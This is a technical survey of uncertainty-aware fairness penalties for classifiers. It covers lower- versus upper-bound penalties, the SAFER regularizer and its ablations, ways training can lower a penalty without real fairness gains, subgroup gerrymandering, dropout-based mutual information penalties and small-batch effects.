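The main argument for a lower-bound penalty is that correcting a gap that arose by chance in the training sample can create a real one. Suppose a lender's classifier approves 50% of each group in the whole population, but approves 55 of 100 people in group A's training sample and 45 of 100 in group B's. Training against the measured disparity might lower A's rate and raise B's until both samples are at 50%. The population rates would then be roughly 45% for A and 55% for B, so the lender would have given up accuracy to introduce a disparity of 0.10 against group A. Some qualified applicants would lose loans, and some other applicants would get loans they could not repay.

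A lower-bound penalty protects the smallest groups least, even when the classifier treats them just as badly as larger ones. If the true approval rates are 60% and 40%, the 95% interval for the difference will exclude zero in about four out of five samples with 100 people per group, but in only about one out of five with 10 per group.

The missing evidence may also never become available. A lender, for example, does not find out whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid. If it rejects most of a small group, it will learn little about equal opportunity for that group, and a lower-bound penalty will continue to leave the disparity unpenalised.

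Decision theory gives a way to weigh the two errors. Let P be the probability that a disparity is large enough to matter. Acting has the lower expected cost when

P > (cost of a needless correction) / (cost of a needless correction + cost of ignoring a real disparity)

In this example, a disparity matters if it exceeds 0.10. With measured rates of 60% and 40% and flat priors, the probability P that the disparity matters is about 0.73 for two groups of 10 and 0.92 for two groups of 100.

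| Relative costs | Act if P exceeds | Groups of 10 | Groups of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a real disparity is 9 times as costly | 0.10 | Act | Act |
| Both errors are equally costly | 0.50 | Act | Act |
| A needless correction is 4 times as costly | 0.80 | Wait | Act |
| A needless correction is 19 times as costly | 0.95 | Wait | Wait |

A developer who insists on being 95% sure a disparity is real before correcting it is acting as if a needless correction were 19 times as bad as ignoring a real disparity. That might be right for a medical model if the correction would mean more missed diagnoses. It is harder to defend for a lender that could equalise approval rates with almost no loss of accuracy.

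The prior also affects the answer. With no data, two independent flat priors imply an expected disparity of one third and a probability of 0.81 that the disparity exceeds 0.10. Observing 6 approvals out of 10 in one group and 4 out of 10 in the other lowers that probability to 0.73. Each flat prior is neutral about its own group's rate, but together they make it likely that the groups are treated differently. A prior that favoured similar rates would give a lower probability from the same data and could reverse the decision for the groups of 10. Anyone who uses a posterior average should therefore be able to justify the prior.

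The choice of bound determines who has the burden of proof. A lower-bound penalty places it on those who say that the model is unfair, so a lender benefits from having little data about group B. An upper-bound penalty requires the lender to show that the model is fair, which gives it a reason to collect more data. This seems better when the lender can collect data cheaply and applicants cannot. It works badly when a group is so small that no feasible amount of data could show that any model is fair. The lender might then be tempted to merge the group with others or stop checking it.

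A developer can use different policies for training and for deciding whether to release the model. Training could use a posterior average, which pushes less against doubtful gaps but doesn't ignore them. The release decision could depend on an upper bound calculated from separate data. If the model failed that check only because the interval was too wide, the developer would know to collect more data before giving up more accuracy.

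## Can a model lower its penalty without becoming fairer?

A model can lower its fairness penalty without becoming fairer, because gradient descent reduces whatever penalty the developer puts in the loss and favours changes that add little prediction error. Treating groups more equally is one way to lower the penalty. Approving nearly everyone or nearly no one also lowers the utility penalty, and other penalties have their own shortcuts.

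### Raising the standard error

A developer might account for uncertainty by dividing the disparity by its standard error and penalising the result, which statisticians call the Wald statistic. But training can change both parts of that fraction. Suppose two classifiers each decide on 100 people from either group:

| Approval rates | Disparity | Standard error | Wald statistic | Lower-bound penalty |
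|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 85% | 0.10 | 0.042 | 2.39 | 0.018 |
| 60% and 48% | 0.12 | 0.070 | 1.71 | 0 |

The second classifier treats the groups less equally but has the lower penalty by either measure. Approval rates near one half have larger standard errors, so a model can lower the penalty by moving both groups' rates towards that value.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* identifies this flaw and proposes SAFER (Significance-Aware Fairness Regularizer), which avoids most of it. SAFER is a smoothed lower-bound penalty with a threshold of about 1.96 standard errors. A stop-gradient holds the threshold constant during each training step.

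The paper's appendix illustrates the difference with a model that has one parameter, θ. The disparity equals θ and the threshold equals 2θ. Training starts at θ = 1, so the disparity minus the threshold is −1.

| | Disparity after one step | Threshold after one step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without stop-gradient | 1.1 | 2.2 | −1.1 |
| With stop-gradient | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.9 |

Without the stop-gradient, training lowers the difference by increasing the disparity. With the stop-gradient, training reduces the disparity, but the difference rises once the program recalculates the threshold.

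The threshold can still drift over many steps, because every change in the predictions affects it. As a check, the paper reports the average threshold during training, which fell from 0.281 to 0.269 across 156 subgroups of Adult and from 0.128 to 0.110 across 35 subgroups of COMPAS. These averages could hide increases for individual subgroups. There was also no comparison run without the stop-gradient, so the results don't show how much drift it prevented.

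The paper reports a separate experiment in which models were trained directly on the Wald statistic with no stop-gradient. There the opposite problem occurred, and standard errors collapsed towards zero. Suppose a subgroup has four qualified members, all with scores so high that their smoothed approval rate is 0.999, while the rate among 5,000 other qualified people is 0.80. Even at a rate of 0.80, all four would be approved 41% of the time. But the estimated standard error is only 0.017, which gives a Wald statistic of 11.9. On Adult, such groups made up 2.7% of the total but accounted for 99% of the Wald penalty.

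SAFER therefore measures the evidence with a likelihood ratio, which compares how well one shared approval rate and two separate rates fit the smoothed counts. Its square root is close to the Wald statistic in large groups but is only 1.3 for the subgroup of four.

The likelihood ratio leaves some of the original incentive in place. SAFER includes an extra term, proportional to the square root of the likelihood ratio, that keeps training going when the main penalty fades. This term has no stop-gradient. For the two classifiers above, the square root falls from 2.41 to 1.70 even though the disparity rises from 0.10 to 0.12. The term has a weight of only 0.003, so the remaining incentive is weak.

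### Changing who is in the sample

Rejecting everyone from a very small minority, the trick that Duong and Conrad warn about, doesn't raise the uncertainty score, because rejected candidates still count towards the group's size. The trick works only if fewer people enter the count. An employer could discourage applications, or screen people out before the formal process begins. Suppose it hires 90 of 100 majority applicants and nobody from the minority:

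| Minority applicants counted | Disparity | Uncertainty score | Utility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.146 | −0.735 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.508 | −0.516 |

Losing four of the five minority applicants improves the employer's score, although it still hires none of them. With the utility score, a smaller sample helps only when the disparity is above 0.5. A lower-bound penalty is easier to manipulate because a smaller sample lowers it at any disparity. For example, the lender approves 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 20 of 50 in group B, which gives a lower-bound penalty of 0.03 on the statistical parity gap. If the lender counted only ten members of group B, four of them approved, the penalty would be zero.

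People can remove applicants from the data even under statistical parity, when gradient descent cannot. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies a company that knows its model is unfair and shows an outside auditor the records that give the best value of the fairness measure the auditor will calculate. The lender, for example, could omit 17 of the 30 rejected applicants in group B, which would raise that group's apparent approval rate from 40% to 61%. The paper's framework includes a supervisory authority that can access the full data, recalculate the measure and check whether the sample was representative. A developer can take a similar precaution during training by deciding which applicants to count before seeing any results and reporting the group sizes alongside the penalty.

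Duong and Conrad's remedy is to merge small minorities into one large group. Suppose an employer hires 40 of 100 majority applicants, 18 of 45 applicants from minority C and none of the 5 from minority D. These are the results of comparing each group with the majority:

| Group | Hired | Disparity | Utility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority C | 18 of 45 | 0 | 0.936 |
| Minority D | 0 of 5 | 0.40 | 0.190 |
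| C and D merged | 18 of 50 | 0.04 | 0.889 |

Merging C and D makes the employer look almost perfectly fair. It also removes the incentive to hire more people from minority D in particular, because hiring two more people from C would close the gap just as well as hiring two from D.

The separate figure for D does not prove discrimination either. At a hiring rate of 40%, five rejections in a row would happen by chance about 8% of the time. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating such a group as unresolved and reporting its size, raw disparity and confidence interval. It suggests looking at other evidence, such as documented practice and the features the procedure uses, if people suspect harm in a group too small for statistics.

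### Exploiting the surrogate

Training can lower a penalty on the gap between two groups' average scores without reducing the disparity in decisions. Suppose the cutoff for approval is 0.50, and training moves everyone in group A from a score of 0.60 to 0.51 and everyone in group B from 0.40 to 0.49. The penalty falls from 0.20 to 0.02, but the classifier still approves everyone in A and no one in B.

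Multiplying the penalty by 50 would correct it in this case. But with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, the classifier approves everyone, so the penalty should be zero, and the multiplied penalty would be 15. The SAFER paper proves that no single multiplier works for both cases. In its experiments, replacing smoothed decisions with average scores raised the log loss on Adult by about 0.14 at the same level of statistically established unfairness.

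A related problem affects one of the best-known surrogates, which Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, based on the decision boundary. The boundary separates the applicants whom a classifier approves from those it rejects. Their surrogate is the covariance between group membership and distance from the boundary:

covariance = (1/N) × Σ (z − z̄) × d

N is the number of people, z is +1 for one group and −1 for the other, and z̄ is the average of z. The distance d is positive for approvals and negative for rejections. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, show that the covariance is a fixed multiple of the difference between the groups' average distances. A covariance of zero therefore means equal average distances, which can coexist with very different approval rates:

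| Group | Distances | Average distance | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 people at +1, 4 at −1 | 0.2 | 60% |
| B | 2 people at +5, 8 at −1 | 0.2 | 20% |

Two people far beyond the boundary offset eight rejections. This shortcut may not reduce accuracy at all. If those two borrowers repaid, moving them even further from the boundary would slightly reduce the log loss.

Yao and her co-authors call such people large margin points. They found that these points made up 7.61% of the test data for Adult, 5.12% for COMPAS and 0.82% for Bank Marketing, a dataset used to predict which customers will open a term deposit. Almost all were on the favourable side of the boundary. The researchers also cite an experiment by Bendekgey and Sudderth in which adding one extreme point to an artificial dataset moved the boundary a long way.

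Their remedy is to replace each distance d with σ(wd), where σ is the same S-shaped function that smooths decisions and w sets its sharpness. Each person then contributes a value between 0 and 1, however far they are from the boundary. These are the disparities that remained on test data:

| Dataset | No fairness penalty | Raw distance | σ(d) | σ(wd), w tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.182 | 0.060 | 0.033 | 0.029 |
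| Bank Marketing | 0.192 | 0.037 | 0.021 | 0.014 |
| COMPAS | 0.281 | 0.039 | 0.034 | 0.030 |

Accuracy differed by less than one percentage point among the three penalised versions. Most of the improvement came from limiting each person's contribution, and tuning w added little. The advantage is clear only on Adult, because results on the other two datasets varied more between runs than between methods. Even the raw distance removed at least two thirds of the disparity on every dataset, so a poor surrogate can still be useful.

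Yao and colleagues also tried correcting the surrogate during training. After each round, they rescaled one group's values so that the surrogate disparity matched the real one. This reduced the remaining disparity on Adult from 0.060 to 0.053 for the raw distance but raised it from 0.029 to 0.037 for the tuned version.

*Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) offers a different replacement,

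tanh(c × max(0, f))

where f is the classifier's output, positive for approvals, and c is a small constant. On an artificial dataset with two features, the paper mapped the real disparity of a whole family of linear classifiers, and this function followed it more closely than two older surrogates did. But the function is zero for everyone the classifier rejects, so the penalty has no slope that would raise a rejected applicant's score.

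A developer can detect this failure by measuring the disparity in the model's actual yes/no decisions throughout training. If the surrogate falls but the real disparity doesn't, the model is exploiting the difference between them.

### Moving unfairness into subgroups

Even a penalty that measures real decisions perfectly covers only the groups that the developer chose. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a classifier that approves every Black man and every white woman, and nobody else. With 100 people in each subgroup, the approvals are:

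| | Men | Women | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| White applicants | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Approval rate | 50% | 50% | |

The disparity is zero by race and zero by sex, so a plain penalty on either would be zero. Accounting for uncertainty doesn't help, because with 200 people in each racial group and 200 of each sex, the utility score is 0.978, close to the maximum of 1.

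Kearns and his co-authors call this fairness gerrymandering and stress that it can be unintentional. Adding attributes creates more ways for it to happen. With five yes/no attributes and 32 subgroups of equal size, there are 26 independent ways for the subgroups' approval rates to differ while every single-attribute disparity stays at zero. Their follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), found that on four real datasets, classifiers trained to be accurate and fair on each attribute separately were still substantially unfair to subgroups.

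A penalty cannot protect every conceivable subgroup. Any classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the group made up of exactly the people it misjudged. Kearns and his co-authors therefore consider only subgroups that a simple rule can define from the protected attributes, such as every combination of race, sex and age band. They treat training as a game between two programs:

1. The Learner trains a classifier.
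2. The Auditor searches for the subgroup with the worst violation.
3. The Learner trains again, taking into account the subgroups that the Auditor has found so far.
4. The two repeat this many times, and the final model chooses at random among the Learner's classifiers.

The Auditor can use ordinary machine learning to search for a rule that predicts the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes alone. A rule that does this well picks out a subgroup that the classifier treats unusually.

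They tested the game on the Communities and Crime dataset, treating 18 of its attributes as protected. They aimed to equalise false positive rates, meaning the rates of favourable predictions among people who don't qualify, across every subgroup that a weighted sum of those attributes could define. The game produced classifiers that approximately achieved this and still made useful predictions. The follow-up study reports large gains in subgroup fairness with a small loss of accuracy.

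However, the Auditor can miss a violation. Kearns and colleagues prove that the search is as hard as agnostic learning, the problem of finding the best rule of a given type when no rule fits perfectly. No efficient method is expected to solve every case. According to *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026), researchers have made much progress on collections of subgroups small enough to check one by one, but have stalled on very large collections.

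Kearns and his co-authors give small subgroups less weight by multiplying each subgroup's difference from the overall rate by its share of the population. A difference of 0.50 for 1% of people therefore counts the same as a difference of 0.05 for 10%. Foulds and colleagues object to neglecting small subgroups because minorities are often the most vulnerable to discrimination.

*Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) proposes a method that trains for fairness across many overlapping sets of subgroups, as long as each set is large enough. The method needs only one adversary, however many sets there are. But a very small subgroup counts only as part of larger sets, where better treatment of other people can offset its losses. The same can happen when minorities are merged into one group.

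An auditor who searches many subgroups also needs to guard against false alarms. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) limits the expected proportion of flagged subgroups that are false alarms. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) separates differences in a model's performance into systematic bias and variance, which helps an auditor tell whether the model's errors for a subgroup lean in one direction or are just more scattered.

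All these searches work only if the data include the relevant attributes. If the lender never recorded disability, for example, training could close the gap between men and women by rejecting more disabled men, and no one could detect this by auditing those records.

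## How well do penalties that account for uncertainty work in tests?

SAFER, the smoothed lower-bound penalty from *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, has been tested in the most detail so far. Its developers, who work for the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, trained models with it on five datasets. They also removed its parts one at a time to see what each contributed.

### From a confidence interval to a penalty

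SAFER starts from a measure of unfairness called the significant excess. This is the lower-bound penalty on the gap between a subgroup's approval rate and everyone else's. It equals the distance from zero to the gap's 95% interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. If three subgroups have intervals of 0.03 to 0.37, −0.05 to 0.35 and −0.20 to −0.08, their excesses are 0.03, 0 and 0.08, and the model's overall score is the mean, 0.037. The intervals come from SAFT, the size-adaptive test by Ferrara and colleagues.

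For training, SAFER uses smoothed decisions and makes the following calculation once per pass through the data:

```
for each subgroup S:
    p1 = smoothed approval rate in S               # n1 people
    p2 = smoothed approval rate of everyone else   # n2 people
    p  = smoothed approval rate of both together

    gap       = |p1 − p2|
    Λ         = 2 × [n1 × D(p1, p) + n2 × D(p2, p)]
    threshold = stop_gradient(1.96 × gap / √Λ)

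    gated     = 0.01 × ln(1 + exp((gap − threshold) / 0.01))
    ungated   = 0.003 × √Λ

loss = log_loss + λ × average over S of (gated + ungated)
```

For equal opportunity, the rates and counts cover only people who qualify. The function D measures how badly a rate of b fits data with a rate of a:

D(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − b)]

Λ is the likelihood-ratio statistic. Its square root is roughly the number of standard errors in the gap, so dividing the gap by √Λ estimates one standard error. The gap exceeds the threshold exactly when √Λ exceeds 1.96.

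The gated term is a smooth version of max(0, gap − threshold). Its slope, which is between 0 and 1, scales how strongly training pushes against each gap. The slope is 0.5 when the gap equals the threshold, 0.993 when the gap is 0.05 above it and 0.007 when the gap is 0.05 below. The stop-gradient prevents training from reducing the penalty by raising the threshold instead of narrowing the gap.

The lender's classifier shows how this works. It approves 54 of the 72 applicants in group A who would repay and 18 of the 30 in group B, a gap of 0.15. If we treat these counts as the smoothed ones, √Λ is 1.49 and the estimated standard error is 0.15/1.49 = 0.101. The threshold is 0.197, which is 0.047 above the gap, so the gate is almost shut. With the same approval rates and more applicants, it opens:

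| Applicants who repay (A and B) | √Λ | Threshold | Gap minus threshold | Gate multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 and 30 | 1.49 | 0.197 | −0.047 | 0.01 |
| 144 and 60 | 2.11 | 0.139 | 0.011 | 0.74 |
| 288 and 120 | 2.98 | 0.099 | 0.051 | 0.99 |

A plain penalty would push equally hard in all three rows.

### What the theory guarantees

The paper proves that the gated term has almost no gradient at a model trained without any penalty, provided none of the model's gaps comes close to its threshold. If every gap is below its threshold by at least m, the gradient shrinks in proportion to e^(−m/0.01). The term therefore puts very little pressure on training to sacrifice accuracy to reduce gaps that may be noise.

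The guarantee depends on that margin, because a gap just below its threshold still receives nearly half of the full push. The guarantee also describes the gradient at one model, and how far training moves from that model depends on how sharply the log loss rises around it.

The guarantee does not cover the ungated term. SAFER needs this term because the gate weakens as training narrows the gap, and the multiplier has fallen to one half by the time the gap reaches its threshold. For the lender's 72 and 30 applicants, the ungated term's slope is about 0.003/0.101 = 0.03, which is small but already three times the slope of the gated term.

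λ multiplies both terms and can be large. At λ = 30, the weight used for SAFER's main result on Adult, the ungated term would push against the lender's uncertain gap about as hard as a plain penalty with a weight of 0.9. A developer who chooses a large λ therefore gets much less protection from noise than they would expect from the gate alone.

### Results on five datasets

The experiments apply equal opportunity to every combination of up to three or four protected attributes. The model is a small neural network that does not receive those attributes as inputs.

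| Dataset | Outcome to predict | Training records | Subgroups | Average people with that outcome per subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | High income | 4,522 | 228 | 4.9 |
| COMPAS | Reoffending | 2,483 | 35 | 35.5 |
| German Credit | Good credit | 500 | 32 | 10.9 |
| Taiwan Credit | Default on a credit card | 15,000 | 285 | 11.6 |
| ACS Coverage | Public health insurance | 25,000 | 71 | 103.5 |

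In COMPAS and Taiwan Credit, the model predicts an unfavourable outcome, so equal opportunity compares how often it correctly flags people in each group who went on to reoffend or default, not how often it approves people who qualify.

The developers trained on only a tenth of the Adult data to make the subgroups small. They repeated the Adult and COMPAS experiments on 100 random splits, with three seeds for each split, and used at least ten splits for the other datasets.

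The closest competitor is a plain penalty on the squared disparity, which uses average scores instead of smoothed decisions. Two further competitors come from FAIRRET, an existing set of fairness penalties. The paper sets a target of halving the significant excess of an unpenalised model and reports the lowest log loss at which each method gets there:

| Dataset | Excess without a penalty | SAFER | Plain penalty | Better of the FAIRRET penalties |
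|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.020 | 0.383 | 0.411 | 0.427 |
| COMPAS | 0.129 | 0.625 | 0.634 | 0.637 |
| German Credit | 0.001 | 0.535 | 0.536 | 0.541 |
| Taiwan Credit | 0.006 | 0.448 | 0.453 | 0.462 |
| ACS Coverage | 0.090 | 0.520 | 0.522 | 0.524 |

SAFER has the lowest log loss on all five datasets. Its lead over the plain penalty is clear on Adult and much smaller elsewhere. On German Credit, the lead is smaller than its standard error, and the unpenalised model had hardly any established unfairness to remove. On COMPAS, the plain penalty's excess is 0.0661, just above the target of 0.0646. Meeting the target would probably raise its log loss slightly, so the table may understate SAFER's lead there.

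Three older methods mostly missed the target. The prejudice remover reached it on one dataset, a method that enforces constraints by reweighting the data reached it on two, and adversarial debiasing did not reach it on any. These comparisons are weaker because the older methods did not all use the same neural network. Some misses were also narrow. On Taiwan Credit, adversarial debiasing reduced the excess to 0.0032, just above the 0.0030 target, with a log loss of 0.457.

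The developers chose each method's penalty weight, λ, from its results on the test data. A lender has to choose λ before seeing the test results and may choose a worse value. Every method had this advantage, so it probably doesn't explain the lead on Adult. It matters more for the small differences, which could depend on which weights the developers tried. For the plain penalty on Adult, they tried 100 and 200 but nothing in between.

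### Which parts make the difference?

SAFER differs from the plain penalty in several ways, so its lower log loss could come from something other than its treatment of uncertainty. The developers therefore trained versions of SAFER that each lacked one part.

Replacing smoothed decisions with average scores raised log loss by about 0.14 on Adult and 0.01 to 0.02 on COMPAS at the same excess. These effects are large, but they reflect the mismatch between scores and decisions, and a penalty that ignored uncertainty could also use smoothed decisions.

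Without the gate, the log loss on German Credit rose from 0.53 at λ = 1 to 0.60 at λ = 5 and 0.69 at λ = 20, about the same as always answering 50%. Giving every applicant a score of 0.70, the share with good credit, would have a lower log loss of 0.61. The full method stayed at about 0.53 up to λ = 20 and reached 0.59 at λ = 100.

The gate made little difference on the other two datasets in this test. On COMPAS, removing it had no effect, which is unsurprising because an audit of the unpenalised model found established gaps in about 29 of the 35 subgroups. On Adult, the two versions performed similarly up to λ = 1, but the version without the gate did worse at higher weights.

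Without the ungated term, the excess on a version of COMPAS with only 993 training records stopped falling at about 0.06, however large the weight λ became. The full method reduced it to 0.018. On Adult, the excess without the term stayed close to that of an unpenalised model at almost every weight.

These tests support a narrower conclusion than the comparison with other methods suggests. Much of SAFER's lead on Adult probably comes from smoothing, because removing it did the most damage there. The gate mainly protects against a badly chosen λ when there is little real unfairness to correct. A plain penalty on the same German Credit data still reached a log loss of 0.536 when the developers chose its weight based on the results.

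Using some measure of the evidence also seems to matter more than which measure is used. The developers compared SAFER with a penalty on the Wald statistic. On Adult, at a log loss of about 0.34, the remaining excess was 0.028 for SAFER and 0.040 for the Wald penalty, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.013 for both. At a log loss of 0.372, both methods had an excess of 0.025.

### Artificial data with known gaps

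SAFER's tests score fairness mainly by the significant excess, which SAFER was built to reduce. So a competing method gets no credit for narrowing a real gap that is too uncertain to count toward that measure. Artificial data can help with this problem because the true gaps are known.

The developers simulated one large group and 34 small ones. A model trained without a penalty should approve 85% of qualified people in the large group. In 24 of the small groups it should approve only 70%, a true gap of 0.15, and in the other ten there is no gap. This table gives the average measured gaps on test data for the 24 disadvantaged groups, with weights that gave the three penalised methods similar log losses of about 0.46:

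| Qualified members in training | No penalty | Plain penalty | SAFER without the gate | SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 0.200 | 0.163 | 0.172 | 0.129 |
| About 34 | 0.126 | 0.099 | 0.120 | 0.080 |
| About 204 | 0.137 | 0.098 | 0.106 | 0.068 |

SAFER left the smallest gaps at every group size, so its advantage here doesn't depend on its own measure. Even the smallest groups benefited, although the gate was usually closed for them. For those groups, the plain penalty reduced the gap by 0.090 on the training data but by only 0.037 on the test data, which suggests that it was partly fitting noise. SAFER reduced the gap by 0.098 on the training data and 0.071 on the test data.

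There were only ten runs, and the paper reports that the differences in significant excess between the methods were not statistically significant. These reductions also came with much higher log loss for all three methods than the 0.356 without a penalty. At a log loss of about 0.38, SAFER's lead over the plain penalty was much smaller, with gaps in the smallest groups of 0.170 for SAFER and 0.182 for the plain penalty.

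### Real gaps that stay below the threshold

A separate simulation measured how often a true gap of 0.15 would pass the threshold of 1.96 standard errors:

| Qualified members (approximate) | Gaps that pass |
|---|---|
| 5 | 9% |
| 30 | 52% |
| 120 | 95% |

The Adult subgroups average 4.9 qualified members in training, so many of them are near the top of this table. SAFER can therefore barely reduce a real disparity in such a group, as stated in the paper's appendix. A lower confidence level would protect small groups better but would also make training respond to more noise.

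The gate also lets through some gaps that are due to chance. Even with a perfectly fair model, up to about 11 of the 228 separate tests could show a gap by luck. The paper suggests correcting for multiple tests as future work, but this would raise the threshold and make real gaps in small groups even harder to detect.

A model can also achieve a low excess by treating nearly everyone the same. The developers retrained SAFER with decision thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. On COMPAS, where half the people reoffended, accuracy was 63% at the usual threshold of 0.5 but no higher than 54% at any other. The excess still fell at every threshold from 0.2 upwards. This suggests that the model often lowered the penalty by giving most people the same answer, even though its scores contained useful information.

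### Uncertainty about the model

Incremona, Pozzi and colleagues (2026), in *A differentiable and uncertainty-aware mutual information regularizer for bias mitigation*, account for a different uncertainty: whether the trained model would give the same answers if its parameters were slightly different. They minimise

(1 − α) × log loss + α × fairness loss

where α runs from 0 to 1. The fairness loss is the mutual information between a person's group and the model's decision, the quantity that the prejudice remover also penalises. The calculation has three steps:

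1. Replace each yes/no decision with the model's score.
2. Estimate how common each combination of characteristics is in each group. Because many combinations are rare, the estimate also uses records of similar people.
3. Calculate the mutual information ten times, each time with a random 20% of the network's parameters switched off, and take the average.

The third step is Monte Carlo dropout. Each pass uses a slightly different network, and the differences between the passes' outputs indicate how uncertain the model is. The finished model also averages several passes when it makes a decision.

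The method has no separate term for uncertainty, but uncertainty affects the penalty in two opposite ways. One is that the penalty shrinks when the model is unsure about individuals. Suppose a classifier approves 60% of one group and 40% of another group of equal size. If its scores are all 0 or 1, the mutual information is 0.020. If it instead scores everyone it approves 0.6 and everyone it rejects 0.4, the mutual information is only 0.0008, although the decisions are the same.

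Disagreement between passes has the opposite effect. If one pass gives the two groups average scores of 0.7 and 0.5, and the next gives them 0.5 and 0.7, the averaged scores are equal and their mutual information is zero. But each pass has a mutual information of 0.021, so the penalty is 0.021. The posterior average in Bayesian fairness works the same way.

Incremona and colleagues' penalty is conservative only for averaged scores, although they describe it as never underestimating the dependence between group and decision. In their own test, it underestimated the mutual information between group and actual decisions by 20–25% where the model was least certain.

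Tests of the method used 50,000 simulated people and the 2001 Dutch census. The census task was to predict whether someone had a high-level occupation, with sex and age as the protected attributes.

| Data and method | Mutual information | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no penalty | 0.0229 | 79.2% |
| Simulated, penalty with α = 0.7 | 0.0113 | 78.7% |
| Simulated, adversarial debiasing | 0.0105 | 78.2% |
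| Census, no penalty | 0.0126 | 79.6% |
| Census, penalty with α = 0.2 | 0.0097 | 77.6% |
| Census, adversarial debiasing | 0.0099 | 77.1% |
| Census, reweighted training data | 0.0097 | 76.1% |

On the census data, the penalty achieved about the same fairness as the two alternatives and better accuracy. On the simulated data, the result depends on the setting. At α = 0.8, adversarial debiasing did better than the penalty on both mutual information (0.0107 for the penalty) and accuracy (77.4% for the penalty). The paper gives no error bars for these results and uses one fixed split of each dataset, so differences of half a percentage point may not be meaningful.

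The percentage reductions in mutual information also make the change in how differently the groups are treated look larger than it is. When the gap between two groups is small, mutual information grows roughly with the square of that gap, so the 23% reduction in the census test corresponds to a gap only about 12% smaller.

Incremona and his co-authors also varied the amount of dropout. Switching off 20–35% of the parameters lowered bias compared with no dropout, but reduced accuracy modestly. A higher α also lowers both bias and accuracy, and they did not compare the two approaches at equal accuracy. The test therefore doesn't show that accounting for model uncertainty gives a better trade-off.

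### Few people or an unsure model?

SAFER and the dropout method can treat the same gap very differently. Suppose a classifier approves one of four people in a small group and 60% of 1,000 others. √Λ is about 1.4, so SAFER's gate is almost shut. If all ten dropout passes give the same confident scores, the dropout method does not discount the gap. The small group has little influence on the mutual information, but only because it is a small share of the population.

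Suppose that two groups have 100,000 members each and the classifier approves 60% of one and 40% of the other, with every score close to 0.5. Sampling error is negligible, so SAFER would apply its penalty if its smoothed decisions reflected the real ones. The dropout method's penalty would be close to zero. A developer worried about small groups needs a method like SAFER rather than dropout.

Luo and colleagues, who put an upper bound on disparity into the training loss, tested a version that limits mutual information while allowing for sampling error. They set a disparity limit of 0.20, to be met with 90% confidence. The method exceeded the limit less than 10% of the time with anywhere from 10% to 100% of the training data. A comparable model with no fairness term exceeded it more than 10% of the time when trained on less than 65% of the data. Because the method uses an upper bound, it becomes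 stricter when data are scarce, whereas SAFER becomes more lenient.

### Images and language

All of SAFER's tests use tables of personal records. Researchers have recently applied fairness penalties to images and text too, but they mostly treat a measured gap as exact.

Accounting for uncertainty could matter in medical imaging. *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (2025) adds a penalty on the difference in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups. The penalty pushes the model to improve predictions for the worst-served group and worsen them for the best-served one at each training step. In one comparison, 90.3% of the patients are non-Hispanic and 4.3% are Hispanic. If the Hispanic group looks badly served only by chance, the model may get worse for most patients.

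*Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) penalizes a smooth approximation to the largest disparity across several demographic attributes. Such a penalty is especially sensitive to sampling error in small groups. The comparison penalties in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* use only a small batch of images at a time, which adds more noise.

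*FairLLaVA* (2026) penalises mutual information while fine-tuning a model that writes about medical images, to try to remove demographic information from the model's internal representations. On two collections of chest X-ray reports and one set of questions about skin images, it outperformed earlier methods on scores that combine quality with equality between groups. Its penalty resembles the one used by Incremona and his co-authors, but does not average over uncertain models.

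*Beyond Model Weights* (2026) tests a fairness term on a diffusion language model, which fills in many words at once instead of writing from left to right. The term makes the model's probabilities for words that refer to different social groups more even, and it lowered the model's bias score. The score could also have fallen because the model mentioned the groups less often, so the researchers measured the total probability of those words. It had fallen too, but they concluded that this alone probably did not explain the improvement. They used bootstrap intervals to check the results, but not in training.

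Other work measures uncertainty in language models without using it in training. Wang and colleagues, whose fairness measure accounts for a model's confidence, asked Falcon-40B-Instruct whether a pronoun referred to a physician or a nurse. The model gave the correct answer, the nurse, a probability of 94.0% when the pronoun was "her" and 83.4% when it was "his". Both answers count as correct, so there is no difference in equal opportunity, but the model was less certain when the nurse was a man.

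*Are you sure?* (2025) applies a similar idea to 11 models that detect hate speech. The models' uncertainty revealed biases against non-white people that ordinary performance scores missed. The paper leaves the use of uncertainty in fine-tuning to future work, and nobody appears to have published a test of a language model fine-tuned with a fairness penalty that accounts for uncertainty.

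## How do the penalty weight and the batch size affect training?

Most training programs calculate the gradient on a small random sample of records, called a batch, take one step, and then draw another sample. This works well for the log loss because it is an average over people, so the batch gradients average out to the gradient on the whole training set. But a disparity is an absolute difference between two averages, so batch disparities don't average out to the disparity on the whole training set.

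### What a small batch does to a disparity

Suppose the lender has 20,000 training records, 5% of them from a minority group, and trains with batches of 64. A typical batch contains three members of the minority. If the classifier approves exactly half of each group, the expected gap in approval rates in such a batch is about 0.25, although the real gap is zero. About 4% of batches contain no minority members at all, so the program needs a rule for those batches.

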